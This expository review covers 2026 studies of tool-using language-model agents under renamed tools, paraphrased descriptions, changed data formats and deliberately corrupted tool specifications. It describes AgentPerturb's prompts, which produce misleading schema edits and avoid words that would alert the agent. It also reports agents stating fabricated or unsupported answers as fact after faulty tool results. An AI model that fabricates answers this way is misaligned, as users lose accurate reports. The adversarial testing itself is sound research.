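To measure an agent's preference for old names directly, Gu and colleagues let it choose. The prompt lists the original name and the synonym as two names for the same action, and both work. For each task, the researchers count the calls made with the original name (nₒ) and with the synonym (nₛ). Interface Reliance, or IR, combines the counts from K tasks:

IR = exp[ (1/K) × Σ log( (nₒ + α)/(nₛ + α) ) ]

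The constant α, set to 1 in the main results, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no overall preference. An IR of 3 means the agent used the original name about three times as often as the synonym on a typical task.

The logarithm matters because agents tend to stick with one name throughout a task. If an agent makes 20 calls with the original name in one task and 20 with the synonym in another, the two ratios are 21 and 1/21. Their ordinary average is about 10.5, which wrongly suggests a strong preference for the original name, while IR is 1, which correctly indicates no preference.

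An agent might also pick whichever name it reads first. To cancel this effect, the researchers run every task twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first. If an agent always picks the first name and makes ten calls per run, it uses the original names ten times in the first run and the synonyms ten times in the second. The first run alone would give an IR of 11, while the two together give 1. In their main text, Gu and colleagues average the counts from the two runs before taking the ratio, but in their appendix they average the logarithms of the two ratios. If an agent uses only original names in one run, 20 times, and only a synonym in the other, once, the first method gives an IR of 7.3 and the second gives 3.2.

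Training raised IR in SciWorld from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B, which had preferred the synonyms before training. In AgentGym's ALFWorld, training raised IR from 0.99 to 4.37 for Gemma3-4B but only from 1.02 to 1.13 for Qwen3-14B.

In AgentBench's WebShop, where renaming hurt performance most, AgentLM-70B had an IR of 0.93, which is close to no preference. One possible reason is that the agent could use either name when it saw both but struggled when the familiar one was removed. Another is that it made few valid calls, since a task with no calls contributes a ratio of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1), or 1. Gu and colleagues do not report the number of calls behind each IR, which would help distinguish these explanations.

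They also tested Qwen3-8B during eight passes over the AgentInstruct training data. On the Database tasks, early training raised the original score while the renamed scores fell and IR rose. The renamed scores recovered with more training. In a similar SciWorld experiment, the gap persisted until training ended. A developer who stops training when the original score looks good may therefore choose a version that depends heavily on familiar names.

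### Supervised and reinforcement training

Training on recorded runs is a form of supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks itself and receives a reward for good results. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* Their test setting, OpenAgent, has 880 questions and 12 tools for looking up places, telephone numbers and ticket prices. Unlike Gu and colleagues, they used a language model to write the synonyms.

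Each test of names altered only one tool. The table shows the percentage of all questions answered correctly after changes to `get_adult_cost_by_name`, which calculates the price of an adult ticket.

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym: `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Small insertion: `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Random identifier: `Tool_r6t7` | 66.8 | 79.2 |
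| Old name forbidden, synonym does its job | 40.8 | 64.3 |

The synonym lowered both models' scores by just under 4 points. Inserting a `1` into the name hardly affected the reinforcement-trained model but lowered the supervised model's score by 15 points. Perhaps the supervised model overlooked the `1` because the name otherwise looked familiar. Chen and colleagues suggested something similar about small parameter changes in ToolQA-D.

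In the last test, the familiar name stayed on the list but was now described as not for ticket prices. This changes what an old name means, so it is a harsher test than a rename. The rate of calls to the forbidden tool was 1.6% before training, 23.4% after supervised training and 4.8% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained model still lost 27 points of accuracy, so calls to the forbidden tool can explain only part of its loss. Adding altered runs to the supervised training data cut the supervised model's relative drop in this test from 50.4% to 4.1%.

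### Merging thirteen tools into five

A product update may also reorganise tools. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) turned ALFWorld's actions into 13 tools and wrote three versions of the specification. Version 1.0 has short names, as in `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. Version 1.1 renames the tools and most of their parameters, giving `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. Version 2.0 merges the 13 tools into five that each cover related actions, so the same move becomes `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

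The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on version 1.0 with two reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit for the result, while GiGPO also assigns credit to individual steps. In the basic set-up, each tool had a one-line description. In the detailed set-up, the descriptions also explained when a tool could be used, and at every step the agent saw which tools were valid and what it was carrying. The agents always had current documentation. The table gives the success rates of the 7B model.

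| Set-up | Training | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Basic | GRPO | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| Basic | GiGPO | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| Detailed | None | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Detailed | GRPO | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| Detailed | GiGPO | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

The untrained model did better with version 2.0 than with version 1.0, so the merged tools were not harder for it to use. After GRPO training in the basic set-up, however, its success rate on version 2.0 fell from 13.5% to 2.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore does not reliably prevent dependence on a familiar interface.

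Renaming alone did little harm to the 7B model, but it affected the 3B model much more. After GRPO training in the basic set-up, the 3B model's score fell from 56.0 on version 1.0 to 19.7 on version 1.1. A tester who tried only the 7B model could easily have concluded that renaming was harmless.

With version 2.0, 81.2% of the GiGPO-trained 7B model's calls in the basic set-up had an invalid format, compared with 4.3% in the detailed one. The invalid calls included `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, whose names are in neither the old specification nor the new one. A count of old names, like the one in PIPE, would miss such errors, so counting all invalid calls as well is useful.

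Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in WebShop with the 3B model, but split the general `Click` tool into five specialised ones. After GiGPO training, success fell from 54.7% to 33.5% in the basic set-up. When the agent also saw its selected product options at every step, in both training and testing, success fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%. The tool descriptions were identical in both set-ups, so better descriptions cannot account for the smaller drop.

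## AgentRobustBench and a study of agent reliability: paraphrased descriptions and changed data formats

PIPE and similar tests change the names of tools. An agent also reads descriptions of the tools and their parameters, and interprets the field names, dates and times that the tools return. Two benchmarks from 2026 change these parts of the interface while giving the agent up-to-date documentation. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to paraphrase the descriptions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) changes naming styles and data formats, probably with a program. In both benchmarks, most models performed only a little worse after the changes.

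### Twenty-two kinds of change

AgentRobustBench consists of 199 tasks from five older benchmarks. In each task, the agent reads one request and a short list of tools, and a program compares its call with a gold call. Zhou and colleagues applied 22 kinds of change to these tasks, which gave them 3,522 altered versions. They tested 21 models: OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. (In another version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, the benchmark has the name RobustBench-TC.)

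The changes fall into four groups, whose names come from reinforcement learning. The last column gives the average drop over the 21 models.

| Group | Types | What changes | Source of the change | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typos in the request; paraphrases of the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions | Language model | 2.7 |
| Action | 6 | A second tool with the same name as the right one (five versions), or several similar tools | Rules; language model for the similar tools | 15.0 |
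| Reward | 6 | A competing tool, with names or labels that mislead about cost or speed | Mostly rules | 40.8 |
| Transition | 6 | An error message in place of the first tool result | Test program | 29.3 |

Zhou and colleagues link each type either to a fault that developers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or to published research. They reread every report they cite and replaced two that described other problems. They acknowledge that no report exactly matches four of the types, including paraphrased tool descriptions.

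The two reports cited for paraphrased tool and parameter descriptions don't show that paraphrasing alone causes trouble in working products. In the one cited for tool descriptions, an agent sent a search tool a request to summarise a document, and the developers fixed this by editing the descriptions. In the other, a parameter description gave "1h ago" as a default value, which the program behind the tool rejected. In both cases the descriptions seem to have needed different information, whereas a faithful paraphrase changes only the wording.

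### How GPT-5-mini paraphrased the descriptions

GPT-5-mini paraphrased each tool description, given the tool's name and the old text. It had to keep the exact meaning and all technical details and constraints, and stay within 20% of the original length. For each parameter description, it received the parameter's name and type, and had to keep any limits on the type and the list of valid values. Tool names, parameter names and types stayed the same, so the old gold calls remained correct and the test needed no adapter.

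Most of the published paraphrases are mild. For example, the description of a tool for a game changed from "retrieve a list of collectable items" to "obtain a list of collectible items", and a parameter description changed from "Name of the game" to "Title of the game".

Each prompt contains one tool's description and nothing about the other tools on the list. If two tools' descriptions differ in a single important word, nothing in the prompt indicates that GPT-5-mini should keep that word. A tester could reduce the risk of losing it by putting the whole list in the prompt.

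GPT-5-mini also paraphrased the users' requests and invented the similar tools. GPT-4o-mini wrote the typos, because stronger models tended to correct them silently or refuse to add any.

### Small drops, and two ways to explain them

| What the language model wrote | Average drop (points) | Range across the 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased tool descriptions | 0.3 | −1.5 to 4.5 |
| Paraphrased parameter descriptions | 0.7 | −1.5 to 5.0 |
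| Paraphrased requests | 2.1 | −1.0 to 8.5 |
| Typos in requests | 7.7 | 3.0 to 13.1 |
| Extra similar tools | 8.5 | 3.5 to 12.6 |

With paraphrased tool descriptions, ten models did worse, eight did better (shown as a negative drop) and three scored the same. The 95% interval around each model's drop extends about nine points either way, so even the largest loss, 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could be chance. The width of the intervals suggests that Zhou and colleagues treated the original and altered results as two independent samples. Comparing them task by task would probably have given narrower intervals. The average over all 21 models is less affected by chance, but every model was given the same tasks and paraphrases, so the result still depends on one sample of GPT-5-mini's output.

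Because the drop is a net figure, it can be zero even when results on individual tasks change. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, scored 63.8% with both the original and the paraphrased tool descriptions, but Zhou and colleagues show a task that it solved only with the original. A user wanted to book a meeting with all Tencent employees who were not travelling, and the only real tool listed an organisation's members. With the original description, the model fetched the list, which was the gold call. With the paraphrase, it reasoned that the tool could not filter people by travel status and made no call.

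The drops may be small because the models understood the new wording, or because they chose tools mainly by name and made little use of the descriptions. The second explanation is plausible because the names are often informative and the average list has only 2.8 to 7.8 tools, depending on the source benchmark. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues found that swapping parameter descriptions had little effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo. A tester could separate the two explanations by running the same tasks with the descriptions deleted. If the scores stayed the same, the paraphrase test would be a poor measure of how well the models read.

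For the same reason, a model that had memorised its tools' names could do well here and still fail PIPE.

Wording probably matters more when several tools can do the same job. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Kazem Faghih and colleagues in which rewording a tool's description changed how often models chose it, by up to a factor of ten. In AgentRobustBench's paraphrase tests, usually only one tool on the list fits the request, so models have little room to choose based on wording.

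The extra similar tools had a much larger effect. GPT-5-mini added `mutation_type.annotate` and `mutation_type.predict_effect`, among others, to a task that needed `mutation_type.find`. The longer tool list is meaning-preserving, like the longer list of functions in PPTC-R. The prompt required the new tools to serve different purposes from the existing one. But if an invented tool could answer the request, the answer key would mark a reasonable choice as wrong.

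### The quality audit

Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, judge samples of the typos and the three kinds of paraphrase, though a separate appendix names the judge as GPT-5. They drew 50 pairs of original and altered text for each type, but four of the parameter samples had no parameter descriptions, which left 46. The audit did not cover the invented tools.

The judge scored each pair from 1 to 5:

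- 5: identical intent and information
- 4: a minor loss in wording that would not change the correct call
- 3: the same intent, but a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous
- 2: the intent has shifted, and the gold call may no longer be the only correct one
- 1: the intent is broken

| Type | Pairs | Mean score | Standard deviation | Scored 2 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 50 | 4.94 | 0.31 | 0% |
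| Paraphrased requests | 50 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Paraphrased tool descriptions | 50 | 4.98 | 0.14 | 0% |
| Paraphrased parameter descriptions | 46 | 4.72 | 0.58 | 0% |

The main measure, the share of pairs scored 2 or lower, is lenient, because a score of 3 means that a parameter is ambiguous, which is enough to make an agent send a wrong value. The published figures imply that 36 of the parameter pairs scored 5, seven scored 4 and three scored 3. If a score of 3 also counted as a failure, 6.5% of the parameter pairs would fail.

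One of the three changed the description of a random-number tool's parameter from "Standard deviation" to "Variance measure". Variance is the square of standard deviation, so if a user asked for a standard deviation of 5, an agent that followed the new description could send 25. The call would succeed but produce numbers with the wrong spread, much like the weather tool that switches to Fahrenheit. This paraphrase arguably deserved a 2. The same task listed tools for booking hotels and describing personality traits, so the error may not have affected the score.

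In another pair, the time an object takes to reach its final speed became the time to reach its maximum speed. The third broadened a search for a city to a search for a "location". Zhou and colleagues point out that parameter descriptions are short and dense, so one word can carry much of the meaning.

The lowest-scoring typo pair has a different fault. The prompt prohibited changes to proper nouns, but the altered request contained "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith". If an agent copied those names into its call, the call would not match the gold call. Some of the 7.7-point drop from typos may therefore come from faulty test material, although the judge found only one such case among 50.

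An audit of this size can find common faults, but even if it found none, the true failure rate could still be several percent. The scores also measure only whether the judge rates two texts as having the same meaning, and some agents may still act on them differently. Zhou and colleagues regard the paraphrase in the Tencent task as faithful, yet it changed what the model did.

### Why the other groups produced larger drops

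The reward group had the largest average drop, 40.8 points, but part of it comes from how the benchmark builds and scores those tasks. In one published case, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The original tool list includes `country_info.capital`. The altered list keeps that tool and adds `cou_info.cap`, which the benchmark treats as the only correct answer. One model chose `country_info.capital` and scored zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards clear names, because only the description identifies the abbreviated tool as the right one. But the published request gives no reason to prefer the abbreviated tool, and most people would accept the model's choice. No model scored above 14% on this type.

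Other tasks in the group give the model a clearer reason to choose one tool over another. One adds "Please use a cost-effective option" to the request, so the agent has to check the cost in each tool's description and not rely on the name, which can mislead. On the basic version of this cost test, o4-mini's score fell by 10.1 points and ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B's fell by 44.2.

These drops are also only partly paired. The six reward types have 696 cases between them, an average of 116 each, but Zhou and colleagues subtract each type's score from the clean score on all 199 tasks. The drop would be too large if the missing tasks were easier than the rest, and too small if they were harder.

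In the transition group, the agent's first call returns an error, and the agent gets full credit if it then repeats the correct call. Retrying is sensible after a timeout, which lowered the models' scores by an average of 15.0 points. It is less sensible after an error about invalid or expired credentials, which lowered scores by an average of 49.0 points. An agent that stopped and told the user about the problem would score zero. One error type is called "schema drift", although the specification does not change. The agent receives a message that the response did not match the declared format, and it is supposed to repeat the same call.

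Zhou and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with the observation, action and reward changes. Its score dropped by 33.1 points on the reward group, compared with 45.0 points for a version trained only on clean tasks. Paraphrasing the tool descriptions did not change either version's score, so there was no drop for the training to reduce.

### One airline response at three strengths

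Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of an agent's reliability, including how consistently it repeats a success and how well it predicts its own failures. One of the twelve is *environment robustness*, which compares an agent's accuracy before and after changes to the format of its tools and data. They define three strengths of change:

- *Mild* changes only the naming convention, for example from `flight_number` to `flightNumber`.
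- *Medium* also changes the format of dates, times and numbers, wraps responses in an outer object and rephrases instructions.
- *Severe* adds abbreviations, converts nested data to flat data or the reverse, and inserts irrelevant text and other noise.

The paper shows an airline response before and after the medium-level changes. The version below adds a `cabin` field, and the mild and severe forms are illustrations that follow the same definitions.

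```
Original
{"flight_number": "HAL123",
 "scheduled_departure_time_est": "14:00:00",
 "status": "confirmed",
 "cabin": "basic_economy"}

Mild
{"flightNumber": "HAL123",
 "scheduledDepartureTimeEst": "14:00:00",
 "status": "confirmed",
 "cabin": "basic_economy"}

Medium
{"status": "success",
 "data": {"flightNumber": "HAL123",
          "scheduledDepartureTimeEst": "2:00 PM",
          "status": "CONFIRMED",
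          "cabin": "basic_economy"}}

Severe
{"status": "success",
 "data": {"flt_no": "HAL123",
          "departure": {"time_est": "2:00 PM"},
          "status": "CNF",
          "cabin": "Y"},
 "notice": "Lounge hours may vary."}
```

The tool definitions change in the same style. A parameter called `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId`, and an adapter restores the old name before the call runs.

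Rabanser and colleagues say that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrased user prompts in another of their tests, but they name no model for the format changes. They do not explicitly say that a program makes these changes, though the changes are mechanical enough for a program to make. Fixed rules would also avoid the kind of error that turned a standard deviation into a variance.

### Which changes lose information

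The mild and medium responses both contain everything the original did, but the medium one has two fields called `status`. The outer field shows that the request worked, and the inner one shows that the booking is confirmed. An agent that reads only the outer field could tell a customer that a cancelled flight is fine, but that would be the agent's error, since the response contains the correct information.

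The medium changes can include switching a date such as 2024-06-05 to the American order, 06/05/2024. An agent that assumes the day comes first will read this as 6 May, and nothing in the response corrects it. If the agent has to send the date back in a later call, the adapter must convert the value as well as the parameter's name, or a call that looks correct will fail. Rabanser and colleagues write that they reverse the parameter mappings, but their example shows only a parameter name being changed back.

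The most doubtful severe change is their abbreviation of `basic_economy` to `Y`. Without a key, the agent has to guess what the letter means, and airlines commonly use Y for ordinary economy. If the airline allows changes to economy tickets but not to basic economy ones, an agent that applied the usual meaning would change a booking it should have left alone. If ordinary economy also became `Y`, no agent could tell from the response which of the two fares was booked. The tester could restore the meaning by explaining the code in the tool's description.

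By contrast, `flt_no` is still readable next to a value such as HAL123. Moving the departure time into an inner object is harmless too, because the agent can still find it. Flattening can be riskier. If a program removed the outer wrapper from the medium response, the two `status` fields would end up at the same level, and one could overwrite the other. Added text preserves the meaning only if it is irrelevant. A notice about another flight's delay, for example, might give an agent a good reason to change its answer.

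If a benchmark combines all these changes into a single "severe" score, the score cannot show whether an agent misread the information or never had it. Each value that a program abbreviates must be checked separately to make sure the agent can still work out the original.

### Results on TauBench and GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues tested only the medium changes, so their results don't show how agents cope with severe ones. They used two benchmarks, TauBench and GAIA. TauBench simulates customer service, and a task counts as solved if the agent leaves the database in the right state. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

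They calculate environment robustness as

R = min(P/C, 1),

where C is the accuracy on the original tasks and P the accuracy after the changes. If an agent solved 16 of the 26 TauBench tasks before and 15 after, R would be 0.94, which corresponds to a relative drop of 6%. The upper limit of 1 hides any improvement. An agent that the changes did not affect at all would sometimes do a little better and sometimes a little worse by chance. Only the worse results would count, and its average R would come out slightly below 1.

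Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 on TauBench, and scores on GAIA were also high. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they include much stronger agents than those in AgentRobustBench. Rabanser and colleagues show the individual scores only in a chart, without exact values.

The medium changes to TauBench go further than ToolQA-D's test of wrapped responses, because they also rename the fields and reformat the times. Most agents still did about as well as they did without the changes. But Rabanser and colleagues did not test a change of units.

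GAIA is a less direct test because the changes also affect the question. In the published example, a question about the population of Paris loses most of its capital letters, gains "Please" and "Thank you", and has its date written out in words. A lower score on GAIA could therefore come from the altered question, the altered tool outputs or both.

Variation between runs makes small effects hard to detect in either benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues ran each original task five times and found that agents often solved a task in one run and failed it in another, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. On TauBench a single task is worth almost 4 points, so a tester would need repeated runs before and after the change to measure a small drop.

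The models differed much more when users' prompts changed. On GAIA, several models that handled the new data formats well did markedly worse on rephrased prompts with typos and abbreviations. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their format changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice, and that they did not test API version changes or database schema migrations.

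## AgentPerturb: a language model chooses, writes and verifies the changes

In AgentRobustBench, a language model paraphrased the tool descriptions, and another model judged a sample of the results afterwards. AgentPerturb, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses language models for more of the work. Language models choose what to change in a task and write the change, and a separate model accepts or rejects it before any agent receives it.

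The pipeline can alter four parts of a task: the user's request, the written procedures for the work, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, and the tool specification. It can make three kinds of edit to each part. A *missing* edit removes information the agent needs, a *redundant* edit adds irrelevant information, and an *incorrect* edit replaces true information with false information. Three of the twelve combinations therefore apply to the tool specification.

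AgentPerturb mainly tests how agents cope with faulty information, not with equivalent interfaces. Its pipeline is still worth studying for anyone who wants to generate variants that preserve meaning, because Xu and colleagues include the prompt templates for every step.

### From a clean task to an accepted one

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also one of the models under test, acts as the selector. It reads a description of the benchmark, the original task and the task's metadata, then returns one part to alter, one kind of change and a short reason. It may choose only a part that the task has, so it can't alter written procedures in a task without any. The selector picks a single combination of part and change, but every task in the experiments came in all twelve combinations, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how the selector's choice affected the benchmark.

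Next, a generator (apparently the same model) receives the text of the chosen part and a list of permitted edits. It returns the changed text, which a program inserts into a copy of the task. The generator never edits the files itself, so it cannot damage the grading scripts by accident.

A missing edit may leave the agent unable to finish without help. In those cases Xu and colleagues add a note to the evaluation: the agent has to ask for the missing information, and a simulated user then supplies it. One published task asks how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The answer depends on two multiples, which are ratios of a company's value to its earnings:

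(buyer's multiple − multiple paid) × earnings = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars

The edit deleted the number 17.1 from notes on the earlier conversation. The answer key stayed the same, and the agent could have asked for the number or found it in a slide deck. Instead, it left that term out of the calculation and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0.

It is less clear how this would work for tools. A user can supply a missing number but not a missing tool, and the paper gives no example of a question that would restore one. It is also unclear whether the agents knew they could ask. The task comes from *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of work for investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. In its standard prompt, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues tell agents that they cannot ask for help or clarification. Xu and colleagues ran their agents in a different program,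 Codex CLI, and the appendix they cite for its prompt contains only the prompts for making and checking the edits.

Finally, a verifier that took no part in the writing applies four checks. The paper does not name the model.

- *Single target:* only the declared part of the task has changed.
- *Goal preserved:* the agent has the same job, with the same correct answer or final state.
- *Solvable:* at least one way to complete the task remains.
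- *Executable:* the task still runs, and the tool calls it declares work on the live server.

The pipeline regenerates any candidate that fails a check, and the verifier is not allowed to repair it. If a benchmark has its own schema validators and tests, the pipeline runs those too.

Part of the last check requires the declared calls to work, but edits to the tool specification are exempt. Some exemption is necessary because a call to an invented tool can never work. However, the exemption also removes the only check in the verifier's prompt that compares the text with the back end, so the verifier has to judge largely from the text whether an agent could still finish the task. An incorrect edit counts as solvable if the agent could detect or repair the error during the task. A weather tool that returned Fahrenheit temperatures labelled "degrees Celsius" might therefore pass, since an agent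 could notice that 64 degrees Celsius is impossible for Paris.

### Writing as the tool's maintainer

For tool edits, the prompt tells the generator to act as the maintainer of a Model Context Protocol server publishing a new revision of its schema. The other prompts use similar roles, such as a hurried user restating a request, so that the new text sounds as if its supposed author wrote it. The generator receives the server's list of tools and the menu below. The weather examples are illustrations.

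| Kind of edit | What the menu permits | Applied to the weather tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Remove an essential tool, a required action from a list of permitted values, or a mandatory parameter | Leave `date` out of the parameters |
| Incorrect | Change the spelling, case or naming convention of a tool or parameter; misspell words in a description; switch an indexing convention | Write `get-weather` where the server accepts only `get_weather` |
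| Redundant | Keep every real tool and add three to six false or near-duplicate ones | Add `weather_lookup`, `city_forecast` and `get_weather_brief`, none of which exists |

An indexing convention determines whether counting starts at 0 or 1. Suppose a PDF tool numbers pages from 1, but its altered description numbers them from 0. An agent that needs the fourth page will request page 3 and get the third page, with no error message. A misspelled tool name, by contrast, fails at the first call. The menu therefore puts silent and obvious faults under the same heading.

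Several general rules protect the answer. Numbers, dates, amounts, names and output requirements must keep their meaning. A tool or parameter must stay recognisable, the text must match the style of the benchmark, and the JSON must remain valid. The generator must not use words such as "fake", "trap" or "benchmark", or hedges such as "maybe", because these might alert the agent. A redundant edit must leave every true fact in place.

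An edit can follow all these rules and still change the specification's meaning, so that it misinforms the agent about how to call a tool. Xu and colleagues wanted this. Their shared prompt describes the ideal edit as one that a careless agent follows and a careful agent finds suspicious. A meaning-preserving variant should give even a careful agent no reason for suspicion, so a tester who borrowed this prompt would have to replace that instruction as well as the menu.

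### Patches instead of rewritten text

When the generator alters a user's request, it returns the whole request in its new wording. For tools, it returns a list of *patch operations*, each of which makes one small change. There are eight:

- two for whole tools: `remove_tool` and `add_fake_tool`
- three for descriptions: `replace_description`, `prepend_description` and `replace_field_description`
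- three for parameters: `remove_field`, `replace_type` and `replace_enum`, where an *enum* is a fixed list of permitted values

The paper does not print a complete patch, but one for the weather tool might look like this:

```
[
  {"operation": "replace_description",
   "tool": "get_weather",
   "new_text": "Return the forecast for a capital city on a given date."}
]
```

A reviewer can see immediately that one description has changed and that it now excludes most cities. If the generator had returned the full list of tools, the reviewer would have to compare every line with the original, because the model could have altered another tool too. The generator also lists the parts it changed and any misleading terms it added, so the reviewer knows where to start.

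Models do make such accidental changes. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) compared ways of changing one value in configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. When Gemini-3.7-flash rewrote the whole file, 97.6% of its outputs also altered something unrelated. Claude Sonnet 5 got 97.6% of its rewrites right, but on 6 of the 83 tasks it succeeded only in some attempts. When a program made the change using only the field's name and new value, all 415 edits were correct. Nearly all the tasks used the same large file, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

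A program can also check a patch before applying it. In *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (2026), a model proposes JSON patches to a shared record, and a verifier limits which parts each step may change. A similar verifier for AgentPerturb could reject, for example, an edit that wrongly removes a tool.

Such a filter can't check whether a new description is true. Davineni likewise assumed that the requested change was correct and tested only whether it was applied faithfully. A patch shows a reviewer which text changed, but someone still has to compare the new sentence with what the back end does.

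The menu for incorrect edits begins with changes to names, but the list of operations also lacks a way to rename a tool or a parameter. The generator could imitate a rename by removing a tool and adding a false one under the new name, although the back end would still accept only the old name. Rewriting a description may have been easier for it. Adapting this format for equivalent variants would require a rename operation that records the old name, so that an adapter can translate the call.

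### Ten models and 600 altered tasks

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents and 25 from Toolathlon, with twelve altered versions of each task, for a total of 600 altered tasks. Ten models attempted every original and altered task once. They included GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, so the agents were much stronger than most of those in the earlier studies.

| Benchmark | Average score, original tasks | Average score, altered tasks | Relative drop |
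|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% |
| Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, the relative drops ranged from 2.5% for Kimi-K3 to 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 26.4% figure for Toolathlon is the fall in the average score. The average of the ten models' individual relative drops is higher, at 29.9%, because several low-scoring models had large relative drops.

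These averages cover all four parts of the task, and tool edits make up only a quarter of the altered versions. Xu and colleagues chart the average drop for each part for five of the models, and tool edits were not the most harmful. Altered procedures caused the largest drop on APEX-Agents, and altered user requests caused the largest on Toolathlon, where one combination, information missing from the request, had a far larger effect than the others.

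Xu and colleagues argue that any difference between the two versions of a task comes from the one part they altered. But with a single attempt at each version, some of the difference must also come from chance. Some edits alter an earlier conversation, but APEX-Agents tasks don't have one, so the generator invented a conversation and then damaged it. If the original version ran without the invented conversation, the comparison measures the effect of adding the conversation as well as damaging it.

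The choice of tasks also limits what the averages show. Xu and colleagues used only the Toolathlon tasks for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, which may have excluded the longest ones. They count 79 tasks in the full benchmark, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe 108 in *The Tool Decathlon*. Xu and colleagues also say they use all 25 tasks of APEX-Agents, but Vidgen and colleagues released 480, and Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* has 240. How the 25 were chosen is therefore unknown, and they may be easier or harder than the rest.

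### Rewritten descriptions and removed tools

Xu and colleagues separated the tool edits by patch operation for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. They compared the model's result on each altered task with its result on the original. The last column below shows the drop as a number of tasks.

| Patch operation | Altered tasks | Drop (points) | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a description | 19 | 21.1 | 4 |
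| Change a list of permitted values | 6 | 16.7 | 1 |
| Add false tools | 23 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 | 1 |

Hunyuan-3-High solved 16 of the 25 original tasks, which matches its score of 64.0 on APEX-Agents, so the table appears to cover only that benchmark. Xu and colleagues ordered the operations by size, from changing one field to removing a whole tool, and found that larger edits did not cause larger drops in score. Rewriting a description, the smallest edit, lowered scores the most.

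They attribute this to the lack of an error message. A tool with a false description still accepts calls, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. A missing tool is easier to notice, and the agent can look for another way to do the job.

Part of this account has direct support. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or an answer might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that its instructions or tools had changed. The runs cover every kind of edit but include no successes, so they can't show whether suspicious agents do better.

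Two studies of faulty tool results help to test the rest, although they altered what tools return and not how a specification describes them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on tasks in which a tool call went wrong. When the tool returned plausible but incomplete data, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied them access to a file, they did so in only 15.3%, and in 78.1% they failed without inventing anything. The incomplete data made failures harder to spot but not more common, since the agents reached the correct answer in 39.5% of those runs and in only 6.6% of the runs with denied access.

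Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found the opposite pattern in success rates. On their ToolMaze benchmark, agents recovered 37.15% less often from corrupted results than from explicit errors. The findings probably disagree because the faults differed in how much they left the agent to work with. An agent can sometimes answer correctly from incomplete data, but a locked file may be the only source of a fact, and an error message helps only if the agent can get the answer another way.

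Hunyuan-3-High probably had such a route. One published edit removes `read_text_file` from the list of tools, but the agents could also use a shell, a command line for running programs, and a single shell command can read a text file. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found that a shell was enough for most of what the APEX-Agents tools do. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 41.1% with the benchmark's specialised tools and 48.5% with only a shell, and GPT-5.5 rose from 39.8% to 44.6%. The drop for removed tools may therefore have been small because the agents had a shell. A customer-service agent with ten fixed tools could do much worse if it lost one.

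The numbers are also very small. The gap between replaced descriptions and removed tools is three tasks, and each task was attempted only once. Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and warn that the groups differ in size and in the tasks they contain. The paper does not report the original score for each group, so some groups may have started with scores too low to fall much.

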